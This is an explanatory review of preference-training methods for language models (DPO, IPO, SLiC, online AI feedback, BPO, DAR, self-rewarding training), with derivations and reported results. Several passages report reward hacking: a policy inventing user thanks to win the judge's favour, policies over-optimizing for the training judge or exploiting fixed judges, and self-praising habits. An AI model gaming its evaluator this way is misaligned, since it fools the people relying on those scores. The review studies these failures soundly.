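# Online AI feedback and self-play for aligning language models: OAIF, SPIN, SPPO and offline preference training

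## Preference training with fixed and with fresh data

Preference training is a stage of language model development that teaches the model to favour better answers over worse ones. It uses comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a verdict on which answer is better. Offline methods learn from a fixed set of comparisons collected before training. Online methods have the model write new answers while it trains. A judge, usually another AI model, then ranks these answers, or the training compares them with reference answers or the output of earlier versions of the model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, is the best-known offline method, and many online methods reuse its loss function or a close relative. Most of the founding experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't describe current models.

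### From one comparison to a training signal

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces its method, online AI feedback (OAIF), with the example of a user who asks for places to visit in Paris. One answer recommends Notre-Dame, while the other advises against Paris and proposes a trip to the French countryside. If a judge picks the Notre-Dame answer, the two answers form a preference pair for the prompt $x$, with the Notre-Dame answer as the winner $y_w$ and the other as the loser $y_l$.

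The model being trained gives each of these texts a probability, the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as $\pi(y\mid x)$. Preference training adjusts the policy's parameters to make the winner more probable relative to the loser.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. It trains the model to reproduce example answers, without using the information that one answer is worse than another. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained on the same set of human comparisons of Reddit summaries with and without the losing summaries. A trained ranking model then compared the results with human-written summaries. Further SFT on the winners alone raised the model's win rate from 45% to 52%, while a loss that contrasted winners with losers raised it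 to 83%. Some of that gain may be due to length, since summaries from the contrastive loss averaged 41 words, against 31 for SFT on the winners.

To get from verdicts to numbers, most methods assume that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

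$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. Because scores put all answers to a prompt in a single order, this preference model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some of the self-play methods therefore drop the assumption that each answer has a score and look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time on average.

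Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the Bradley-Terry model in two stages. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model $r_\phi$ on their verdicts by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Then the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy so as to maximise

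$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward answers that the reward model scores inaccurately, or collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

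Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with a language model given instructions for comparing answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) provided some early support for this practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, finding that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

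### The DPO loss and two relatives

RLHF is cumbersome because the policy has to generate text throughout the reinforcement-learning stage and PPO needs additional networks that can be as large as the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one can pursue the same objective with an ordinary classification loss on the preference pairs.

The derivation starts from the best possible policy for a given reward. Fix a prompt and define

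$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A few lines of algebra, which Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write out in full, turn the RLHF objective divided by $\beta$ into $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is $\pi = \pi^*$. In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the reward.

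Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley-Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is $\beta\rho$, where

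$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

measures how much more the policy has come to favour the winner over the loser than the reference model does. Fitting the policy to the recorded verdicts by maximum likelihood then means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\rho)$$

averaged over the dataset. There is no separate reward model, and the policy generates nothing during training.

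Guo and colleagues' DPO experiments use $\beta = 0.1$. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so $\rho = 0$ and the policy implies a 50% chance that the Notre-Dame answer wins. If that answer becomes twice as probable and the countryside answer half as probable, $\rho$ is $\log 4$, and the implied chance rises only to 53%. To reach 90%, the ratio of the two probabilities has to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. An answer's probability is a product over all its tokens, so if both answers have 100 tokens, it is enough to raise each token's probability by about 12% in the Notre-Dame answer and lower it by about 10% in the countryside answer.

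Each training step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, weighted by $\sigma(-\beta\rho)$, so pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly get the largest weights. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) put the same quantity $\rho$ through different functions:

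$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max(0,\; 1-\beta\rho)$$

The SLiC line follows the version in Guo and colleagues. *SLiC-HF*, which introduced the original version, compares plain log-probabilities without a reference model. It also adds a term that trains the policy to reproduce a target answer, which keeps the policy near its starting point.

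IPO addresses a weakness in DPO. In a small dataset, an answer may appear only once or twice and win or lose every recorded comparison. Under Bradley-Terry, a 100% win record requires an infinite gap in reward, so the DPO loss keeps falling as $\rho$ grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO instead sets a finite target for $\rho$. Azar and colleagues consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, one of which always wins. DPO puts all the probability on the winner for any $\beta$. IPO gives the winner 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$, so the penalty still limits how far the model moves from the reference model.

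But their demonstrations are toy problems with two to four possible answers, and it is unclear how much of this applies to language models, where developers can also stop training early. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses as one family, corresponding respectively to the logistic, squared and hinge losses of ordinary classification. On a summarisation task, they found similar performance across the family once they had tuned $\beta$ for each loss. Changing the loss is therefore unlikely to bring large gains, which gives more reason to look at the pairs.

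### Who wrote the answers, and when the feedback arrives

Any of these losses can be computed on preference pairs from any source. Two properties of the source matter, and researchers often conflate them.

- **Online or offline** is about feedback. Training is online if a judge labels new answers while training goes on, and offline if all the labels existed beforehand.
- **On-policy or off-policy** is about authorship. Answers are on-policy if the model now in training wrote them, and off-policy if they came from people, from another model or from an older version of the same model.

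Guo and colleagues define both "online" and "on-policy", but their definition of online training already requires the current policy to generate the answers, so the two terms mean nearly the same thing in their paper. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the two distinctions separately in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) divide online methods into on-policy and off-policy ones in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*.

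DPO on a public dataset is offline and off-policy, while OAIF is online and on-policy. If a judge rates a stronger model's answers during training, the feedback is online but the answers are off-policy. Offline training is almost never on-policy. Even if the SFT model wrote every answer in the fixed dataset, the answers are on-policy only for the first update, because that update changes the model.

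Iterative, or semi-online, training falls between these extremes. The model writes a batch of answers, a judge labels them, the model trains on them for a while, and then the improved model writes the next batch. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the whole range with one parameter, $s$. They generate answers with a copy of the model, which they sync with the trained model after every $s$ training updates. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when $s = \infty$, because the copy then never changes. They also tried intermediate values of 5, 10 and 100. Most methods called "iterative DPO" are closer to the offline end, since they train on an entire dataset before generating again.

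### The two distribution shifts of offline training

Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a fixed dataset can fail to match the policy. An initial shift occurs when another model wrote the answers, so the pairs contain text that the policy would rarely produce and lack the mistakes it actually makes. A gradual shift occurs even when the SFT model wrote every answer, because training moves the policy away from the SFT model while the dataset stays the same. For example, if the policy starts padding its answers halfway through training, the dataset may contain no pair that penalises padding, because the model that wrote the answers did not pad them.

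As evidence for the initial shift, Guo and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-2 Large, a small OpenAI model from 2019, assigned to various summaries. It assigned clearly lower probability to summaries by Google's PaLM 2-S than to its own, both those that human raters had liked and those they had not. One would expect roughly this result from any two different models, and it doesn't show how much the mismatch harms training.

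The *SLiC-HF* experiments give more evidence about harm, but it is mixed. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the policy's own summaries kept getting longer without settling at a stable length. When the SFT model wrote the summaries and a trained ranking model ordered them, training converged. They suspected that the other models' text caused the instability. Yet the best checkpoint of the unstable run won 82.9% of comparisons with the human-written summaries, against 86.2% for the stable one. That gap is hard to interpret because the ranking model that labelled the stable run's training pairs also judged the win rates. When a separate reward model did the labelling, the stable method scored 82.4%. In this experiment, the initial shift seems to have made training less stable without making the best result much worse.

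Developers can reduce the initial shift with little extra training. When the model that wrote a dataset is not available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the dataset's winning answers, so that it starts closer to the model that wrote them. This fine-tuning does not reduce the gradual shift.

One experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues comes close to isolating the gradual shift. Their offline run used answers from the starting model itself, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so there was no initial shift. The task was mathematics, and a program checked the final answers, so a judge's preferences had no effect either. Accuracy on the Math500 problem set was 47.4% before training and 53.7% after offline DPO. Every variant with fresher answers scored between 57% and 59%, including the one that refreshed the copy of the model generating its answers only once every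 100 updates. The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so the differences among the fresher variants could be noise, but the gap between them and offline training is probably real.

RLHF trains the policy on its own current answers, but the reward model that scores them has usually learned from an older dataset, and the answers become less like that dataset as training continues. Retraining the reward model along the way is possible but makes the process more complicated and expensive. Guo and colleagues gave this as one reason for using a prompted language model as the judge.

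### How the experiments measure quality

Most results in this field are win rates, which are the share of comparisons in which a human or AI judge prefers one model's answer to another's. A win rate means little unless the reader knows the opponent and the judge. Three automatic benchmarks come up repeatedly.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers and also judges other models' answers against them. Because such judges tend to rate longer answers higher, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced the length-controlled (LC) win rate in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a regression that predicts the verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then recompute the win rate with the length difference set to zero. Changing GPT-4 Turbo's prompt from asking for concise answers to asking for detailed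 ones raised its plain win rate against its own standard answers from 23% to 64%, but raised its LC win rate only from 42% to 52%.

MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups, spread evenly across eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. An AI judge marks the answers out of ten, and papers usually report the average. Arena-Hard, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes it, uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on anonymous models' answers. For each prompt, GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with one from another version of GPT-4. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), by Arena-Hard's developers, reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings at a cost of $20 per evaluation.

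On open-ended instructions, with a reward model as the training judge, Lanchantin and colleagues report LC win rates of 27.3% for the starting model, 53.2% after offline DPO, 81.6% with a refresh every ten updates and 83.1% with fully online training. The order matches the mathematics results, but the gap between offline and online training is far wider. An eight-billion-parameter model that beats GPT-4 Turbo four times out of five has presumably learned something about what AI judges like as well as how to give better answers. A second judge, GPT-4o, also gave lower win rates overall, so the size of the gap is less reliable than its direction.

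The methods differ mainly in where their answers and labels come from. They also differ in which reference model the policy has to stay close to or, in the self-play methods, which opponent it has to beat. In the table, SPIN stands for self-play fine-tuning, SPPO for self-play preference optimisation, Nash-MD for Nash mirror descent, INPO for iterative Nash policy optimisation, MPO for magnetic preference optimisation and DNO for direct Nash optimisation.

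| Method | Who writes the answers | Who labels them | Reference or opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, IPO, SLiC | Other models or the SFT model, before training | People or an AI judge, before training | Reference: the SFT model |
| OAIF | The current policy, at every update | A separate language model with a prompt | Reference: the SFT model |
| Self-rewarding | The policy, at the start of each round | The policy itself | Reference: the previous round's model |
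| SPIN | A dataset supplies the winners, the previous round's model the losers | Nobody; the dataset's answer always wins | Opponent: the previous round's model |
| SPPO | The policy, at the start of each round | A preference model | Opponent: the previous round's model |
| Nash-MD | The current policy and its opponent | A preference model | Opponent: a mixture of the current policy and the reference model |
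| INPO | The policy, at the start of each round | A preference model | Opponent: the previous round's model, alongside a fixed reference |
| MPO | The current policy | A preference model | Opponent: the policy itself, alongside a reference that changes periodically |
| DNO | The policy, at the start of each round, and GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Opponent: the previous round's model |

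## Online AI feedback (OAIF): a judge labels each new pair of answers

OAIF is close to the simplest way to run DPO online. It keeps the loss and the frozen reference model but replaces the dataset with a loop in which the current policy generates two answers and a prompted language model selects the better one. Guo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published the method in February 2024.

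### One training step

Training starts from an SFT model and a list of prompts. It needs no stored answers and no human labels. Each update goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt $x$ and sample two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, from the current policy, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Show the judge the prompt and both answers and ask it to reply "1" or "2". Take the probabilities that the judge gives to those two tokens and rescale them to add up to one.
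3. Swap the two answers, ask again and average the results. The answer with the higher average becomes the winner $y_w$.
4. Compute the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss on the pair, with the SFT model as the reference, and change the policy's parameters by one gradient step.

Each update in the experiments used 128 prompts. The judge's instructions for summaries define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. For dialogues about helpfulness, the judge has to choose the more helpful and honest answer, and for dialogues about harmlessness, the one that is helpful and harmless, with harmlessness taking priority.

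Step 3 swaps the answers because language models tend to favour an answer partly for its position in the prompt. Suppose that coming first adds $b$ to an answer's log-odds of winning, and that answer A's log-odds would be $d$ without this bias. A then gets a probability of $\sigma(d+b)$ when it comes first and $\sigma(d-b)$ when it comes second. The average is above one half exactly when $d$ is positive, whatever the size of $b$. With $d=0.5$ and $b=1$, the two probabilities are 82% and 38%, so the preferred answer changes with the order, but the average of 60% still favours A. Real position bias may vary from pair to pair, and then it only partly cancels.

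Step 4 hides a complication. In offline DPO the parameters $\theta$ affect only the loss, but here they also determine which answers the policy writes. Writing $\ell_\theta$ for the loss on one pair, the gradient of the expected loss has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(y_w,y_l)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_w,y_l)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(y_w,y_l)\,\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big]$$

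Guo and colleagues keep only the first term. They stop the gradient at sampling and labelling, treating the two answers and the verdict as constants. The second term is the kind of quantity that RLHF has to estimate. Estimates of it are noisy, and reducing the noise usually takes an extra network, which DPO was meant to avoid. The term would also push the policy toward writing pairs with a low loss, including pairs that it already ranks correctly but in which both answers are poor, so dropping it probably does little harm. Each update is then an ordinary DPO step on a dataset of one batch.

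### Results against offline training and RLHF

The experiments used three datasets: Reddit posts to summarise (TL;DR) and two sets of dialogues from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, an extra-small version of a Google model from 2023, and the judge was the large version, PaLM 2-L. The offline runs used the human-labelled pairs from each dataset. Three human raters then scored answers from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

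| Task and loss | Online wins | Tie | Offline wins | Mean score, online | Mean score, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| TL;DR, IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| TL;DR, SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

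In a four-way comparison on TL;DR, raters preferred online DPO's summary 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%, with ties making up the rest. Online DPO also produced much longer summaries, and both human and AI raters tend to prefer longer ones. Guo and colleagues therefore sorted the summaries into six groups by length, and online DPO's had the highest average quality at comparable lengths.

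They also tracked the TL;DR runs over time, using another Google model, Gemini Pro, to compare the policy's summaries with the SFT model's. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply from about step 3,500, which they attributed to overfitting on the fixed pairs. Online DPO kept improving and moved ahead after about 4,000 steps. Offline DPO was no worse for the first few thousand steps, and stopping it in time would have avoided the drop. The human raters saw the best checkpoint of each run, so the drop doesn't explain their results in the table.

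Gemini Pro's judgments matched human preferences on about 70% of pairs, about the same rate as PaLM 2-L's. That is accurate enough to detect large differences between methods. It also helps that the evaluating model did not label the training pairs.

### Fresh answers or a better judge?

Guo and colleagues' offline runs used human labels on other models' answers, while their online runs used PaLM 2-L's labels on new answers from the policy itself. They conclude that training on fixed data from other models limits DPO and that online feedback fixes this. But the labeller and the answers both changed, so the table alone can't show how much each contributed.

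Their runs with smaller judges suggest that the choice of judge mattered a lot. The next table gives online DPO's win rate on TL;DR against four opponents, according to Gemini Pro.

| Judge during training | Against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.31% | 35.80% | 41.30% | 50.44% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 52.45% | 63.89% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 82.38% | 87.46% |

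With an XS judge, the same size as the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO almost two times in three. Human raters saw a smaller gap, with mean scores of 3.41 for online and 3.46 for offline. Fresh answers labeled by the XS judge therefore didn't beat old answers labeled by humans. The judge's labels were presumably worse than human ones, though, and fresh answers may have made up part of the difference. An offline run with PaLM 2-L's labels would have been informative, but the paper doesn't include one.

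The result on Helpfulness was the opposite. Training a PaLM 2-S policy online with the weaker XS judge gave a 59.44% win rate against offline DPO, compared with 89.26% when PaLM 2-L was the judge. A weak judge can therefore improve a stronger policy, perhaps because comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one. The TL;DR runs used a different task and a different policy, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

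RLAIF trains a reward model on PaLM 2-L's preferences, then uses it to train the policy. Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with that reward model as the judge. The resulting policy beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained directly on PaLM 2-L's preferences. Both online runs used fresh answers and the same loss, so the difference came from the judge. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the age of the reward model's training data, but the reward model may instead have been less accurate than PaLM 2-L from the start. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

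Other researchers have changed the labeller while keeping the answers fixed. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter model on some of Anthropic's human labels and used it to relabel the remaining pairs. Offline DPO on its labels matched or beat offline DPO on the human ones, according to a separate reward model. Judges of up to eight billion parameters, trained the same way, did about equally well, and GPT-4 with only a prompt sometimes did worse than the small model. Human labels are evidently noisy enough for a labeller to improve on them without any fresh data.

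Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, went further by weighting each pair by how far apart the weak judge scored the two answers. Their method used 20% of the human labels and outperformed standard DPO trained on all of them, though they ran each experiment only once. The steep effect of judge size in OAIF may therefore be specific to judges that are prompted but not trained for the task.

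Even for prompted judges, a larger judge does not always lead to much better results. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with online DPO, using three sizes of GPT-5 as judges. The win rates against the SFT model were 53% with the smallest judge, 58% with the middle one and 55% with the largest. Each judge evaluated its own run, so these win rates aren't directly comparable.

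*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) cites earlier evidence that gains credited to AI feedback come largely from using a judge stronger than the model that wrote the SFT answers. In those experiments, SFT on GPT-4's own answers did better than the feedback pipelines. Guo and colleagues did not try the equivalent for OAIF, which would be SFT on answers from PaLM 2-L.

*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of fresh pairs more cleanly. Its offline baseline used answers from the SFT model, and the same reward model labelled the pairs in every run. Drawing fresh pairs at every update raised DPO's win rate against human-written reference answers from 72.0% to 77.2% on TL;DR, from 82.2% to 90.6% on Helpfulness and from 77.5% to 96.9% on Harmlessness. That reward model's scores also determined the win rates, so the true gains may be smaller. Still, fresh pairs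 probably account for part of OAIF's lead, and PaLM 2-L's labels probably account for much of the rest.

### Changing the policy by changing the judge's prompt

If developers using OAIF change what they want from a model, they only have to edit the judge's instructions and run the training again. With RLHF, they would first have to collect new labels and retrain the reward model.

Guo and colleagues tested how the judge's prompt affected answer length on the Helpfulness task. In one version, they told the judge to choose the shorter answer when two were similar in quality. In another, they made brevity a separate criterion. Average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to about 90 with the first version and 40 with the second. Quality scores from human raters also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26. The SFT model scored 3.19, so the 90-token policy kept about 60% of the improvement over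 SFT, while the 40-token policy kept less than 10%.

The researchers also used the judge's prompt to fix an unexpected problem. In early runs, the policy learned to add a line to its answers in which the user thanked it for being so helpful. They stopped this by adding a sentence to the prompt that told the judge to count such answers as unhelpful.

A judge can easily spot length and invented user replies. The paper suggests that the same approach would work for qualities such as impartiality, but does not test them.

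### BPO: a reference model that moves with the policy

OAIF samples answers from a policy that keeps changing, but penalises that policy for moving away from a fixed SFT model. Xu and colleagues argue that the policy should instead be penalised for moving away from the model that wrote the current pairs, which they call the behaviour model. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an update based on sampled behaviour is reliable only near the policy that produced the samples.

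BPO uses the same losses with the behaviour model in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At regular intervals it copies the current policy into the behaviour model, which then writes the next batch of answers. The number of labelling rounds, $F$, can range from one, which is offline training, to one round per update.

The policy in their experiments was Gemma-2B, a small Google model. With new pairs at every update, the moving reference raised DPO's win rate from 77.2% to 89.5% on TL;DR and from 90.6% to 93.5% on Helpfulness. Two rounds of labelling gave 80.2% on TL;DR and 89.1% on Helpfulness, with no more labels than offline DPO. The two-round result matters most for teams with human labellers, who can't wait for new labels after every update. To check that the benefit didn't come only from a better reference model, Xu and colleagues gave ordinary online DPO a fixed reference that BPO had already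 trained to convergence. This version still did clearly worse than BPO.

The version with new pairs at every update has an odd property. As the algorithm is written, the behaviour model is then an exact copy of the policy whenever the loss is computed, so $\rho=0$ for every pair. At that point the gradients of the three losses are

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla\rho, \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = -\tfrac{1}{\beta}\nabla\rho, \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = -\beta\,\nabla\rho$$

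They all point in the same direction and differ only in scale. The penalty for drifting also has no effect, because the policy has not yet moved away from its reference. At this setting, BPO effectively removes the anchor rather than moving it, so the learning rate is the main limit on how far the policy moves.

Two results fit this interpretation. The DPO, IPO and SLiC versions of BPO had nearly the same average win rates, at 93.6%, 93.7% and 92.8%. Training was also unstable, and quality deteriorated early on. Xu and colleagues fixed this by training and merging five LoRA adapters (small sets of add-on weights). Making the reference model follow the policy more slowly did not help.

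It also makes the evaluation harder to trust. A policy with no anchor can become over-optimized for its training judge's score, and the same judge measured the win rates. Oh and colleagues used the same reward model for online DPO with a fixed reference, but also tested the policies on standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. On the harmlessness data, Qwen3-1.7B reached a 98% win rate while its benchmark accuracy fell by five points. Some runs of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B collapsed, and one collapsed policy answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about a rigged election. Training with the same judge on the helpfulness data caused no such damage. BPO's gains may be real, but confirming them would require a different judge.

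Later work is divided on moving references. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if mislabelled pairs have distorted a policy, using it as the next reference carries the distortion into the next round. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the principle behind BPO. It found that reinforcement learning was stable when each update was limited relative to the policy that had generated the samples, but collapsed when the limit was relative to a recomputed version of that policy.

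### Direct Advantage Regression: scores in place of verdicts

OAIF gives the policy the same label whether an answer wins narrowly or by a wide margin. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has the judge score each answer separately to preserve the margin. The method, DAR, samples four answers to a prompt and subtracts their average score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage $A$. It rescales the advantages to a standard size across the batch, then trains the policy to reproduce all four answers, with larger weights on the better ones.

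The weights come from an objective with two penalties, one for distance from the SFT model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and one for distance from $\pi_t$, the policy that wrote the answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\big] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

DAR thus combines OAIF's fixed reference with BPO's moving one. The same algebra that gives the best policy for RLHF gives a best policy here, and fitting the model to it turns into supervised fine-tuning with the weight

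$$w = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\kappa}} \exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\alpha+\kappa}\right)$$

The first factor reduces the weight of answers that have become much more probable than they were under the SFT model, and the second raises the weight of high-scoring answers. DAR caps $w$ at 20 to keep any single answer from dominating an update.

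In the main experiments $\alpha+\kappa$ was 0.05, which makes the second factor very steep. Ignoring the first factor, an answer reaches the cap at 0.15 standard deviations above average, and its weight falls to 0.05 at 0.15 standard deviations below. The scores therefore work mostly as a filter that keeps above-average answers and discards the rest, and much of their extra detail goes unused.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge. The table shows win rates against the reference model, according to GPT-4 Turbo. The numbers in brackets are average lengths in characters. "Best-of-four SFT" means fine-tuning on the highest-scoring of four answers.

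| Method | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, human labels | 67.2% (160) | 81.3% (275) | 77.9% (115) |
| Online DPO, as in OAIF | 78.5% (207) | 89.8% (654) | 83.6% (45) |
| Best-of-four SFT | 98.1% (409) | 88.3% (502) | 84.4% (51) |
| DAR | 98.3% (250) | 92.7% (362) | 85.8% (51) |

Online DPO also beat offline DPO in this test, which used open models and was run outside Google, although the two methods again differed in labeller as well as in how fresh their data was. DAR did best on all three tasks. On Helpfulness, its answers were little more than half as long as online DPO's, so length can't explain that win. Best-of-four SFT nearly matched DAR on TL;DR, as expected if DAR's weights act as a filter, but its summaries were much longer.

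Scores may also be more accurate than verdicts. He and colleagues found that scoring each answer separately and picking the higher score agreed with human preferences more often than the judge's verdicts did, for every judge they tried. For Qwen2-72B-Instruct on TL;DR, agreement was 75% with scores and 71% with verdicts. But they measured the accuracy of verdicts separately for each order of the answers, then averaged the two accuracies. OAIF averages the probabilities from both orders before deciding, which can cancel position bias, so its verdicts may be more accurate than this comparison suggests.

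Another way to get more out of each label is to choose which pairs to send to the judge. Oh and colleagues tested a method that selects the prompts on which the policy is least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. It prevented some of Gemma-2B's collapses, but it had no consistent advantage over picking pairs at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

### Judges that learn during training

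OAIF, BPO and DAR each keep the same judge throughout training. If the policy learns to exploit a weakness in the judge, as it did with the invented thank-you messages, somebody has to notice and intervene.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, automated part of this. Their judge scores answers against a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. During training, a second language model compares the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version and turns the differences into new criteria. These can catch habits nobody foresaw, such as including praise for the answer's own relevance. With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, the growing lists gave gains of up to 8% over fixed ones.

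Rewriting the judge's instructions may not be enough when the judge is weak. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories with a judge built from the same model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments with Haiku as the judge. They used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert, and training directly on its scores set the upper limit for improvement.

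When the judge stayed fixed, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps. At their best checkpoints, Qwen had achieved only 8% of the possible improvement and Haiku 39%. Repeatedly rewriting the judge's instructions based on the expert's comments brought both to about 35%, which helped Qwen but was no better than the original prompt for Haiku. Most of that gain came in the first round. Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's written assessments of the policy's latest answers brought Qwen to about 80% with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training, and Haiku to 100% with 10 times fewer. Judges trained only on the expert's numerical scores were much easier for the policy to exploit.

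## Self-rewarding models: the model judges its own answers

In self-rewarding training, one model both writes the answers and scores them, so each round of training changes the judge as well as the policy. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), mostly at Meta, introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. A frozen reward model limits how good a policy can get, and they hoped a judge that kept improving would raise that limit. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls the method the first widely noted recursive training loop and the origin of the way such loops typically fail.

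### The training loop

The model needs some skill at judging before the loop can start. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written and ranked by people. The first set had 3,200 instructions with good answers. The second had 1,630 examples of judging, each with an instruction, an answer, a short justification and a score out of five. Open Assistant has no scores or justifications, so they generated these with a model fine-tuned on the first set and kept only those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

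Each round then goes as follows:

1. Write new prompts by imitating a handful of existing ones.
2. Sample four answers to each prompt from the current model.
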